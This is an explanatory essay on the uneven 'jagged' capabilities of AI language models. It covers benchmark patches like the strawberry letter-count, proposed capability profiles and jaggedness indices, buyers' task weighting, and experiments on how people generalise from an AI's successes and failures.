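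By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and a Gemini 3.5 model all correctly counted three r's in "strawberry", according to the software company Opper's *How many r are in strawberry*. Fable's answer also included a remark that the question had become a famous test. In April, ChatGPT's official account had celebrated its success on the question with the words "at long last". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* (2026) reported that users soon found it miscounted the r's in "cranberry", and that a journalist got another wrong answer from GPT-5.5. In June, *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reported that ChatGPT still had trouble counting the n's in the days of the week.

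### Was it a general improvement or a patch?

A correct count of the letters in "strawberry" is evidence about similar tasks if the model has become better at handling letters, but not if developers trained it on that one question. Rabe and colleagues found in November 2025 that leading models could answer the original question but still made mistakes on misspelled or made-up words. They also present evidence that some developers had trained their models on the strawberry question. A chatbot may also answer correctly by writing a short program to count the letters, as Breunig says leading chatbots now do whenever they can. This is good enough for most users, although the underlying model may be no better at spelling.

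Even a fix aimed at the cause of a failure may not help with closely related tasks. Rabe and colleagues gave a small experimental model extra information about how each token is spelled. The model then counted letters correctly 27% of the time, up from 13%, but it couldn't spell any of the test words backwards with or without the extra information.

AI systems do improve in general, but a weakness can remain almost unchanged. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) compared three sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models. Accuracy at giving the length of a word or random string rose from 70% in the smallest to 88% in the middle and 96% in the largest. But the middle and largest models were each right only 0.5% of the time when asked to copy a passage from a long text, given the positions of its first and last characters. The best of the eight models in the study scored below 7%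 on this task, which an ordinary computer program can do instantly.

These models were fairly small, so their scores don't show how the strongest ones would do. The scores are still a reason for assessors to try similar questions that haven't become famous before treating one repaired failure as evidence of general improvement. Users did this with "strawberry" by trying one more word.

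## The view that a profile of strengths and weaknesses should replace an overall rating

Some researchers think assessors should list what an AI system does well and badly instead of giving it an overall rating. They think sceptics and optimists are wrong to argue about whether a system is better or worse overall than its showcase achievements suggest.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, make the fullest case for replacing an overall rating with a profile of strengths and weaknesses. They work at Google DeepMind, but the paper gives their own opinion, not the company's. They expect users to make much the same error that Brooks warned about. Someone who sees a system do one task very well may overestimate its *floor*, the level it reaches on every kind of task, and trust it too much. If developers published a profile with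 each model, users could look up the task they care about.

### What goes into the profile

Morris and colleagues describe three ways of choosing the tasks:

- *Cognitive abilities*, such as reasoning and memory. Psychologists' lists usually have ten to twenty headings, few enough to publish with a model. But researchers have yet to establish that high marks on such tests lead to good practical work by an AI system, and a list based on human psychology may leave out skills that people lack.
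- *Practical skills*, such as writing and coding. Buyers can understand these more easily, but there are far too many. One American list has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. Any shorter selection is partly arbitrary.
- *Deployed impacts*, meaning the tasks for which people actually use AI. These may suit policymakers best, but they change with the economy, and the data always describe what has already happened.

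The choice of which skills to list affects how even a model's profile looks. A model could look even on a list of office skills and very uneven on a list of cognitive abilities.

### The jaggedness index

To make different tasks comparable, Morris and colleagues express each result as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average (z). They then clip z, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. Otherwise a task that people can hardly do at all would produce an enormous score and swamp the rest. The clipped scores make up the jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is the *jaggedness index*, J:

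J = √(average of (z − mean z)²)

J is 0 if a model is equally far above the human average on every task, or equally far below it on every task. The index therefore measures how uneven a model's performance is, and the mean z measures how good it is overall.

Their worked example uses two older Google models and two tests. AIME is a mathematics competition with 15 questions, on which people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which is (13.2 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. ARC-AGI-1 is an earlier set of Chollet's visual puzzles, on which people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 41% puts it 1.02 standard deviations below that average.

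| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (z) | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual puzzles (z) | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mean z | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| J | 1.50 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better on average and also smoother, because it improved more on the puzzles than on mathematics.

Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and leave proper measurement to later work. They are right to be cautious, since the fall in J is weak evidence about Gemini. With two tasks, J is half the gap between the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro was so close to full marks in mathematics that a later model could gain at most 0.5 standard deviations there, compared with 2.6 on the puzzles. Almost any large improvement would therefore have reduced J. Even a model with perfect marks on both tests would have a J of 0.47, because full marks are worth 2.50 in mathematics and only 1.57 on the puzzles.

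The two human averages also come from different populations. AIME contestants are strong school mathematicians who have qualified through an earlier competition, whereas the puzzle scores come from ordinary adults, most of whom would do very badly on AIME. If comparing the models with ordinary adults raised both mathematics scores to the cap of 3, J would rise to about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro without any change in the models.

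Adding tasks helps only if someone chooses them carefully. Suppose an assessor kept the single puzzle test but tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on five similar mathematics competitions, with a z of 1.99 on each. J would drop from 1.50 to 1.12 because most of the profile would be mathematics.

Clipping causes a more serious problem as models improve. Suppose a model's unclipped scores are 6 on one task and 1 on another. After clipping they are 3 and 1, so J is 1. If its successor scores 12 and 4, both scores are clipped to 3 and J falls to 0. The successor is then rated perfectly smooth, although the gap between its unclipped scores has grown from 5 to 8. Morris and colleagues admit that the cap is somewhat arbitrary and suggest a median-based alternative. With the cap, even the most spectacular showcase achievements, such as proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century, count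 as no more than a 3.

### Jaggedness and danger

Later in their paper, Morris and colleagues apply the idea to safety and governance. They imagine two models that need different precautions. One is very persuasive but often gets its facts wrong, and the other is good at hacking and easy to talk out of its safety rules.

It's less clear whether jaggedness itself is dangerous. Morris and colleagues argue that a model with superhuman skill in one field and little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences. But they also argue that a very uneven model might be safer than a smooth one, because it would need people to help with the parts of a plan it couldn't carry out. They call for research to resolve the question. The risk at a given J could therefore be higher or lower, depending on where the model is strong and weak. They also suggest that a large change in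 J could be an early warning, but someone would still have to look at the profile to find out what the warning was about.

They make more definite predictions about jobs. They expect a highly jagged system to complement workers, who would still be needed wherever it is weak. A smooth system might have little effect on employment until it became cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly and in large numbers. They give no data for this hypothesis. If it is right, a government that tracked only average capability could fail to see whether the change would be slow or sudden.

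### Ten abilities and one total

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) had already produced a detailed profile by the time Morris and colleagues wrote. *A Definition of AGI* defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The researchers took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results, and scored each out of 10.

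| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (%) | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total, which is the number people quote, could mislead. A system could score 90% while remembering nothing from one day to the next, and this "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing the whole profile.

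Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how a strength can hide a weakness. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, but a programmer who pasted an entire codebase into each conversation might never notice. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. A showcase achievement that depended on one would be real, but it would hide a weakness that might matter in a job lasting several weeks.

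Adding up the ten scores also implies that a gain in one ability makes up for an equal loss in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this and recalculates the total using a range of averages that penalize low scores increasingly heavily. One is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. Across the whole range, GPT-5 drops from 58% (its total in the first version of the Hendrycks paper) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. The stricter measure makes GPT-5 look much further from human level, but it also makes progress look faster, because the score more than triples from GPT-4 to GPT-5 instead of roughly doubling.

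Neither total is the correct one. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but counting its missing memory as 1% would raise that to about 39%. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

Another way to get a verdict from a profile is to require a pass on every line. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the Hendrycks definition this way and concludes that the models in the 2025 study don't qualify as AGI. It also asks researchers to disclose their choices of tests and weights, because a respected psychological theory doesn't settle them. Those choices are still open. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues proposed another framework based on human cognitive abilities. Google DeepMind,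 where most of them work, launched a public contest to build tests for the framework (Burnell and Kelly, 2026).

### Predicting success from a profile

A profile is more useful if it predicts how a system will do on a task that nobody has tried. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called ADeLe. It has 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences or understanding other minds. Each scale describes levels of demand from 0 (none) to 5 and beyond. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and on a sample of them its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

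Next, they gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time on questions that demand no more than that on any other scale. For knowledge of natural sciences, Llama-3.1-405B's ability was 4.3. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly, but Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the hardest questions many times would push this below 40%. Its ability would stay at 4.3, because ability doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains.

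In a simplified example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25, so an assessor who compared averages would expect success. But the profile predicts failure, because the task demands 4 of the second ability and the system has only 2.

To predict whether an AI model would answer a question correctly, the researchers trained a statistical model on the demand ratings and each AI model's past results. They measured how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the AI model had got right than to one it had got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. The method averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. The drop to 0.75 matters to buyers because their work may be unlike any benchmark.

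A system's average score can't predict which questions it will answer correctly, because it gives every question the same chance of success. It therefore does no better than a coin flip, which scores 0.5. But that is a weak baseline, since an assessor with one overall ability estimate and a difficulty rating for each question would also beat it. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their scales predicted almost as well as all 18, so a useful profile may need several scales but probably not all of them.

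*Nature* published the work in 2026. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft's research arm, gives a prediction accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. If this is the share of questions predicted correctly, the gain is moderate, because GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right and always predicting success for it would have been correct 71% of the time.

Microsoft also reports that a model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a more demanding one. A "reasoning" score in a profile could therefore mislead as badly as an overall score. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where researchers discussed this problem as the jingle fallacy, treating two things as the same because they share a name. When asked to show their opinions by where they stood in the room, the researchers showed almost no agreement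 about what "reasoning" means for an AI.

The 15 models are now old, and the strongest was OpenAI's o1. The ADeLe Team, which developed the scales, acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version. Even o1 and its contemporaries often succeeded on questions at the battery's highest level, so testing current models properly would require harder questions. Some scores also rest on little data, such as those for understanding other minds, which used only about 300 questions.

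### When the buyer's tasks differ from the benchmark's

An organisation may care more about how often a system will fail in the organisation's own work than about which abilities the system has. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) models this in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, and shows that losses in use exceed losses on a benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation most often gives the system are the ones it handles worst.

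Suppose a benchmark gives equal weight to drafting letters, summarising contracts and checking invoices. System P is much better at some of these tasks than at others, while system Q performs about equally well on all three. Firm A mostly checks invoices (10% letters, 20% contracts, 70% invoices), and firm B mostly drafts letters (70% letters, 20% contracts, 10% invoices). These figures are invented, and the example treats all errors as equally serious.

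| Error rate | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 2% | 10% |
| Contracts | 5% | 10% |
| Invoices | 20% | 10% |
| Benchmark average | 9% | 10% |
| Firm A | 15.2% | 10% |
| Firm B | 4.4% | 10% |

P wins on the benchmark, but firm A should buy Q. Its expected error rate with P is 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × 20 = 15.2%. The difference from the benchmark is

sum over tasks of (share of the firm's use − share of the benchmark) × error rate

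which is positive for firm A, at 6.2 points, and negative for firm B, at −4.6. Firm B would have been too pessimistic about P if it had believed the average.

The same calculation shows which improvements are worth paying for. Halving P's errors on invoices would raise its benchmark average by 3.3 points but firm A's results by 7. Gans concludes that developers should report scores by task category so that buyers can apply their own weights. Reuel, Kochenderfer and Koyejo (2026) make a related criticism, that a plain average treats every benchmark question as equally valuable.

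An earlier version of the model, Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), suggested that users would generally fare worse than the average implied. In its main example, a bridge has spans of 2 and 8 metres, and a long span represents an area where the AI knows little. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones, so an AI model can improve everywhere and remain just as jagged.

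The pessimistic part of the example depends on how the benchmark samples tasks. An engineer who measured the bridge at random points would also get 6.8, but users don't choose their tasks at random. If they mostly use AI where they have found it reliable, as firm B does, they will have fewer failures than the benchmark predicts. The bridge example allows for this too, since a walker who can see the supports can keep to the short spans. The new version is better because its result depends on what each organisation does.

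### Choosing, forecasting and regulating

Many people have to act on a single answer, whatever the merits of a profile. A buyer has to choose one system, and a regulator has to decide whether a rule applies to a model. Forecasters want one line on a graph, which is partly why Epoch AI calculates its Capabilities Index. The ADeLe Team object that this index has only one dimension and that its scale can shift as models and benchmarks change. But a forecaster can't easily tell from 18 lines that move at different rates whether AI progress is speeding up.

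An essay by Stanford AIMS Lab argues that the statistical case against benchmark numbers and the practical case for them are both correct, because people use the numbers for different purposes. A public score may be good enough for researchers tracking progress but inadequate for someone deciding on a product or a policy.

Buyers can turn a profile into a single number by weighting the scores according to their own work, as firm A did. The resulting ranking is right for that firm, though other firms may need a different one. This works only if the profile covers what the buyer needs. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) finds that existing benchmarks' coverage of the organisational side of work is limited and uneven. A firm may find a score for writing reports but nothing on how well the system performs when three departments must agree on a report.

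Regulating AI systems by their average score can be dangerous. Suppose two models are scored out of 10 on five abilities. One gets 9 for hacking and 3 for everything else, an average of 4.2, and the other gets 6 for everything. A rule that required extra safeguards above an average of 5 would apply only to the second model, which is the wrong one if hacking ability becomes dangerous at 8. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that an AI able to create a pandemic or attack a power grid could arrive before AGI does. Morris and colleagues note that the leading companies already look for peaks in particular dangerous abilities under their safety frameworks, so a threshold doesn't have to be based on overall capability.

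A model with one high score may not be able to cause a catastrophe. Morris and colleagues point out that planning a biological attack, for example, takes both reasoning and specialist knowledge. A rule could require scores of at least 8 for hacking and 5 for planning and still produce a yes-or-no result. Such a rule would suit concerns about a model acting alone better than concerns about misuse, because a human accomplice could do the planning.

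A company can also mislead with a profile by advertising the best of the 18 scores, just as it can by featuring its best benchmark. Morris and colleagues concede that the information might confuse users, and they haven't tested whether seeing a profile helps people judge a model more accurately.

The best argument for keeping an overall measure is that nobody can test for every dangerous ability. A profile that omits a skill cannot show when a model becomes exceptionally good at it. Morris and colleagues think that as a model's general abilities improve, it becomes more likely to excel at something dangerous, because specialised skills build on general ones. If AI abilities do tend to improve together, an assessor who sees a model get better at almost everything would have reason to look for abilities that nobody has measured yet.

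## Experiments on how people infer from one AI result to another

A showcase achievement can make people overrate an AI system only if they generalise too far from it. Researchers have tested this by showing people some of a system's results and asking them to predict others. Most of the AI models they used are old, and in two experiments the researchers scripted the results. These limitations matter less than they would in a test of AI, because the experiments study what people expect. But expectations may also have changed since 2023, when chatbots were new to most people.

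### Do people expect an AI's abilities to go together?

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, paid 203 online workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the participants estimated their own score. Half also estimated another person's score, and the other half estimated the score of an "AI system". Two-thirds of the participants then saw the real scores before starting the next set.

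Participants who saw no scores thought the AI had beaten them by 3.0 points out of 12 on average, but that another person had beaten them by only 0.8. Feedback reduced this bias, but after all 16 sets, people still rated the stronger AI about 0.6 points above a person who had done equally well.

Kelly and colleagues also estimated how closely people thought the four abilities were related. Participants expected much higher correlations between topics for the AI than for a person, although the two had almost the same pattern of scores. The weaker AI answered 29% of the questions correctly on art, 31% on cities, 52% on video games and 63% on mathematics. Participants at first underestimated it on mathematics and video games. As they saw its poor results, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including those two.

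Participants noticed some differences between topics, so they weren't treating the AI as having only one ability, but they expected its performance to be more uniform across topics than a person's. This is a stronger assumption than the one Brooks describes, in which people apply the human pattern to a machine. In the prediction formula, it means using a higher r than the human one.

This experiment doesn't establish whether that r is too high for real AI systems, because its "AI system" was a composite of several models. To match the human scores, Kelly and colleagues chose a different model for almost every topic, from the UnifiedQA and GPT-3 families. The weaker "AI" was a small version of UnifiedQA on art and cities, a larger version on video games, and a GPT-3 model in mathematics. Someone who expected a single system to be fairly consistent might have been right about each of these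 models, even though the composite was not consistent.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured more directly how much people carry over from one task to the next. Its 240 American participants used one simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, with ten rounds of each. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and varied the order of the tasks.

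Participants who ended one task 10 points more confident in the assistant started the next about 3 points more confident. Someone who finished a task believing the assistant was right 90% of the time would therefore start the next about 18 points more confident than someone who finished at 30%.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, which seems too strict. Participants dealt with one assistant throughout, and if assistants that are good at one task tend to be good at others, it would be a mistake to judge each task from scratch. The right amount of carry-over depends on how strongly real systems' scores correlate across tasks, which scripted answers can't show. Still, a carry-over of 3 points in 10 is modest, and roughly what the formula gives if the true correlation is about 0.3.

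Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction after each answer, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence). A mistaken first impression could therefore last for some time, even if it was not very strong.

### The ability model and human projection

Both of these experiments concern inference from one subject to another. The overrating argument, that people who see a system do something hard will assume it can do easier things, is also about difficulty. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) turned this idea into a formal model with two parts.

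One part is the ability model, which people use sensibly to judge each other:

1. Whoever does the tasks has a single level of ability, which the assessor doesn't know.
2. Each task has a single level of difficulty, which the assessor does know.
3. Success becomes more likely as ability rises and less likely as difficulty rises.
4. Success on a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one.

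The other part is human projection. The assessor doesn't know which tasks are difficult for the AI, so they rely on what is difficult for people:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × real difficulty for the AI

When λ is 0 there is no projection, and when λ is 1 the assessor uses human difficulty alone.

In an invented example of the ability model, a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak system solves 80% of easy problems and 15% of hard ones. The table gives the correct conclusions to draw from a single result.

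| Result seen | Chance that the system is strong | Chance that it solves another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 38% |
| Success on an easy problem | 54% | 39% |
| Success on a hard problem | 80% | 51% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 32% | 29% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 20% | 24% |

An assessor learns much less about a system from its success on an easy problem than from its failure on one, but only if "easy" means easy for the system. If human difficulty is unrelated to the system's results, success on a problem that people find hard is no more impressive than any other success.

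In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It solved 82%, compared with 67% for adults recruited online, but its success rate on a problem was unrelated to how many people had solved it. It failed about one in five of the problems that nearly everyone got right.

The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results on ten problems each. On average, participants gave it about a 90% chance of solving the problems that people found easiest and a 65% chance of solving the hardest, but it solved about 80% at every level of difficulty.

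Yet their average prediction was 80%, almost exactly right. They judged the system's overall ability on these problems well but misjudged its strengths and weaknesses.

### What a hard success does to people's estimates

In the next stage, participants predicted ChatGPT's result on one of the ten hardest problems. They then saw how it had done on a different problem, either very easy or very hard, and could revise their prediction. Success on a hard problem raised their estimates more than success on an easy one did, and failure on an easy problem lowered them more than failure on a hard one did, as the ability model predicts.

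Difficulty mattered more for successes than for failures. In Dreyfuss and Raux's regressions, moving from the easiest to the hardest problems increased the effect of a success by about 13 percentage points and reduced the effect of a failure by about 5 points. So people react more strongly to impressive results, even when a problem's difficulty has no bearing on the system's other results.

But in this experiment, a strong reaction to a success on a hard problem would usually have made people more accurate, because they were predicting the result on another hard problem and had started out too pessimistic about those. The overrating argument concerns their estimates for easy problems, which the experiment didn't test. Dreyfuss and Raux avoided easy problems because people's predictions for them were already close to 100% and had little room to rise. If that is typical, a showcase achievement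 can't raise expectations on simple tasks much, because they are already too high.

Two recent studies also suggest that people expect too much of AI on simple tasks even when they haven't seen a showcase first. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,237 Americans on small tasks such as naming Olympic medallists or finding spelling mistakes. Some participants only predicted how long the tasks would take, while others did them, alone or with GPT-4o. The predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but people who used the AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. On the easier version of each task, using AI saved no measurable time. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) similarly reports that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks. Both studies concern time and effort rather than whether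 the AI answers correctly, so they support the point only indirectly.

### Do failures change more minds than successes?

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgments about questions in 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then change the estimate.

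In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people did not change their estimates, which is some evidence against the idea that people generalise wildly from one result. To learn more from each participant, Vafa and colleagues chose later pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when people would change their estimates. Over 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance of a change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

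This gives limited support to the view that failures mislead more than successes. The figures are for the chance of *any* change, however small, and a larger response to failure can be correct. In the invented example above, an easy failure cuts the chance that the system is strong from 50% to 20%, while an easy success raises it only to 54%, and neither response is biased. Vafa and colleagues noticed the same pattern in BERT's predictions, where a right answer to a basic question about colour hardly affected what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer did.

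Dreyfuss and Raux have stronger evidence that a failure can lead people to underrate a system. It comes from a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. Dewey's answers are mostly very useful, but it sometimes misunderstands a question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat and advice on brands of baby food are both useless, but a person could more easily make the mistake about installation.

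The researchers found pairs of real conversations like this, in which parents had rated the two answers equally useless but one much more reasonable than the other. They showed 451 parents or expectant parents the reasonable mistakes and 454 the unreasonable ones. Confidence in the chatbot fell 80% further among those who saw the unreasonable mistakes. When then offered a link to Dewey or a link to parenting articles, 39% of them chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group. Afterwards, 1.3% of them used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the others.

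The figures for later use come from only about 20 people, so the choice of link is better evidence. The parents' reasoning may have been sound. Someone unfamiliar with Dewey could fairly conclude from an answer about baby food that it often misreads questions. That conclusion was wrong about Dewey, but it could be right about a worse chatbot.

### An experiment that found little effect

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that errors on easy tasks discouraged people from using an AI tool more than errors on hard ones, although the researchers had expected this. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. The researchers scripted the results so that one, three or five attempts failed, always on either the simplest diagrams or the most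 complex.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The average was 23 cents among people who had seen errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents among those who had seen errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

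This doesn't rule out a small effect. Anthis and colleagues designed the study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, and their results are compatible with a difference of up to about 3 cents. They also asked people before and after the experiment how useful they expected AI to be. Easy errors lowered these expectations significantly more than hard ones did (p = 0.036). Silly mistakes may therefore lower people's opinion of a tool without much reducing what they will pay to use it.

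These findings probably conflict less with Dreyfuss and Raux's than they appear to. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants had to draw a conclusion from a single result, whereas Anthis and colleagues showed participants ten results and a summary that included the error rate. Someone who already knows that a tool fails three times in ten has less reason to guess its ability from one odd mistake.

Participants didn't make full use of the error rate either. If they had taken it at face value and cared only about their expected winnings, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a fall of 20 cents. Their actual bids fell by only 6 cents. They had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, which may explain some of their caution. The rest looks like the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found.

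Anthis and colleagues found that only people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Perhaps people who follow AI have learned to expect strange mistakes, in which case projection should fade as the technology becomes familiar. But the researchers didn't plan this comparison in advance, and people who follow AI news probably differ from others in many ways.

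### All or nothing

People who misjudge an AI system may still learn to use it well if they can watch it work. Dreyfuss and Raux showed that human projection can prevent this. They imagine a firm that has easy and hard tasks and can assign each one to its staff or to an AI. The firm knows how able its staff are, fully projects human difficulty onto the AI, and sees the AI's results only on the tasks it gives the AI.

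Suppose the firm gives the AI only the hard tasks, and the AI does better than the staff. Because the firm assumes that a single level of ability determines performance on every task, it concludes that the AI must also be better at the easy tasks and hands those over too. If the AI does worse than the staff, the firm concludes that the AI is worse at everything and stops using it. In both cases, the firm stops dividing the work between the AI and the staff, even if that was the most profitable arrangement.

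This is why partial adoption is never an equilibrium in their model. In an equilibrium, the firm makes the choice that looks best given its beliefs, and those beliefs fit the results of that choice as well as the ability model allows. Using no AI is always an equilibrium because the firm never sees results that could correct its pessimism. Full adoption is an equilibrium if the AI looks more able than the staff when the firm fits a single ability to the AI's results on both kinds of task.

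To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux chose two sets of mathematics problems from their collection. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, and the AI solved 66% of each. Participants made 60 practice choices between a person and the AI, seeing the result each time, and then assigned ten problems of each kind. The expected numbers of correct answers were:

| Assignment | Easy | Hard | Total |
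|---|---|---|---|
| People on easy, AI on hard | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI on both | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People on both | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI on easy, people on hard | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 |

Fifty-nine participants worked with an AI called "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other 58 worked with a "black box", and their instructions avoided any comparison with a person. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything and 55% chose the best split, compared with 15% and 73% in the black box group.

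More than half of each group therefore found the arrangement that, according to the theory, can't last. The theory assumes full projection, but most participants evidently projected less. Dreyfuss and Raux also chose the success rates to make giving everything to the AI as tempting as possible, so 34% isn't an estimate of how often firms do it. Giving everything to the AI was also a fairly small mistake. It lost participants 1.2 correct answers out of 14.4, while refusing to use the AI at all would have lost them 4.3.

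The effect of the humanlike presentation is better established than the improvement in people's choices. In an earlier, larger sample of 309 people, fewer participants gave everything to the black box, as in the later sample, but they weren't more likely to choose the best split. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants in the earlier sample had misjudged which problems people found harder. The researchers told the later participants which set was at grade-school level and which was at high-school level.

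### Can a better model do worse in practice?

Vafa and colleagues argue that a more capable model can perform worse than a less capable one because people use it for the wrong things. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user gives the first model only arithmetic problems, and it gets them all right. After seeing the second model solve a multivariable problem, the user trusts it with all three subjects. If the user asks it the same number of questions in each, it gets a third of them wrong.

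The second model has still solved twice as many problems. Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm the wrong answers do, so Vafa and colleagues scored eight models under different assumptions about that harm. The scores measure how well people's expectations matched each model's actual answers.

When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest (0.466). This weighting suits a user who relies on a model whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, which suits a user who needs 99% confidence, Alpaca scored highest (0.392) and GPT-4 lowest (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

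A gap of 0.013 is weak support for that conclusion. Because mistakes are weighted so heavily, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. They were apparently a little over 60% confident in both models on those questions, so they overestimated GPT-4 by only a percentage point or two more than Alpaca. These beliefs were also simulated by BERT, for 500 sampled pairs of questions, rather than collected from actual participants.

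GPT-4's lead at the 50% threshold is about eight times as large, but it doesn't prove that people understood GPT-4 better. Someone who gave every model a 60% chance of answering each question correctly would also score higher on the more accurate models.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a related conclusion with a purely mathematical model, in which a worker paired with an AI decides how much effort to put into each project. If the worker overrates the AI, a more powerful version can make the combined results worse over some range, because the worker's effort falls by more than the AI improves. If the worker underrates the AI, a better version still improves the results, but more slowly. The model shows how overrating an AI could do harm but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

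### Professionals

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were members of the public, but professional expertise doesn't always help people judge AI. Dreyfuss and Raux cite the 2023 experiment behind the phrase "jagged frontier", in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. They also cite a study in which high-quality AI predictions didn't make radiologists' diagnoses more accurate, because the radiologists gave the predictions the wrong weight.

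Experience with the results doesn't necessarily correct such errors. Qi and Wang describe a trial by METR, published in 2025, in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards the developers still believed they had saved time.

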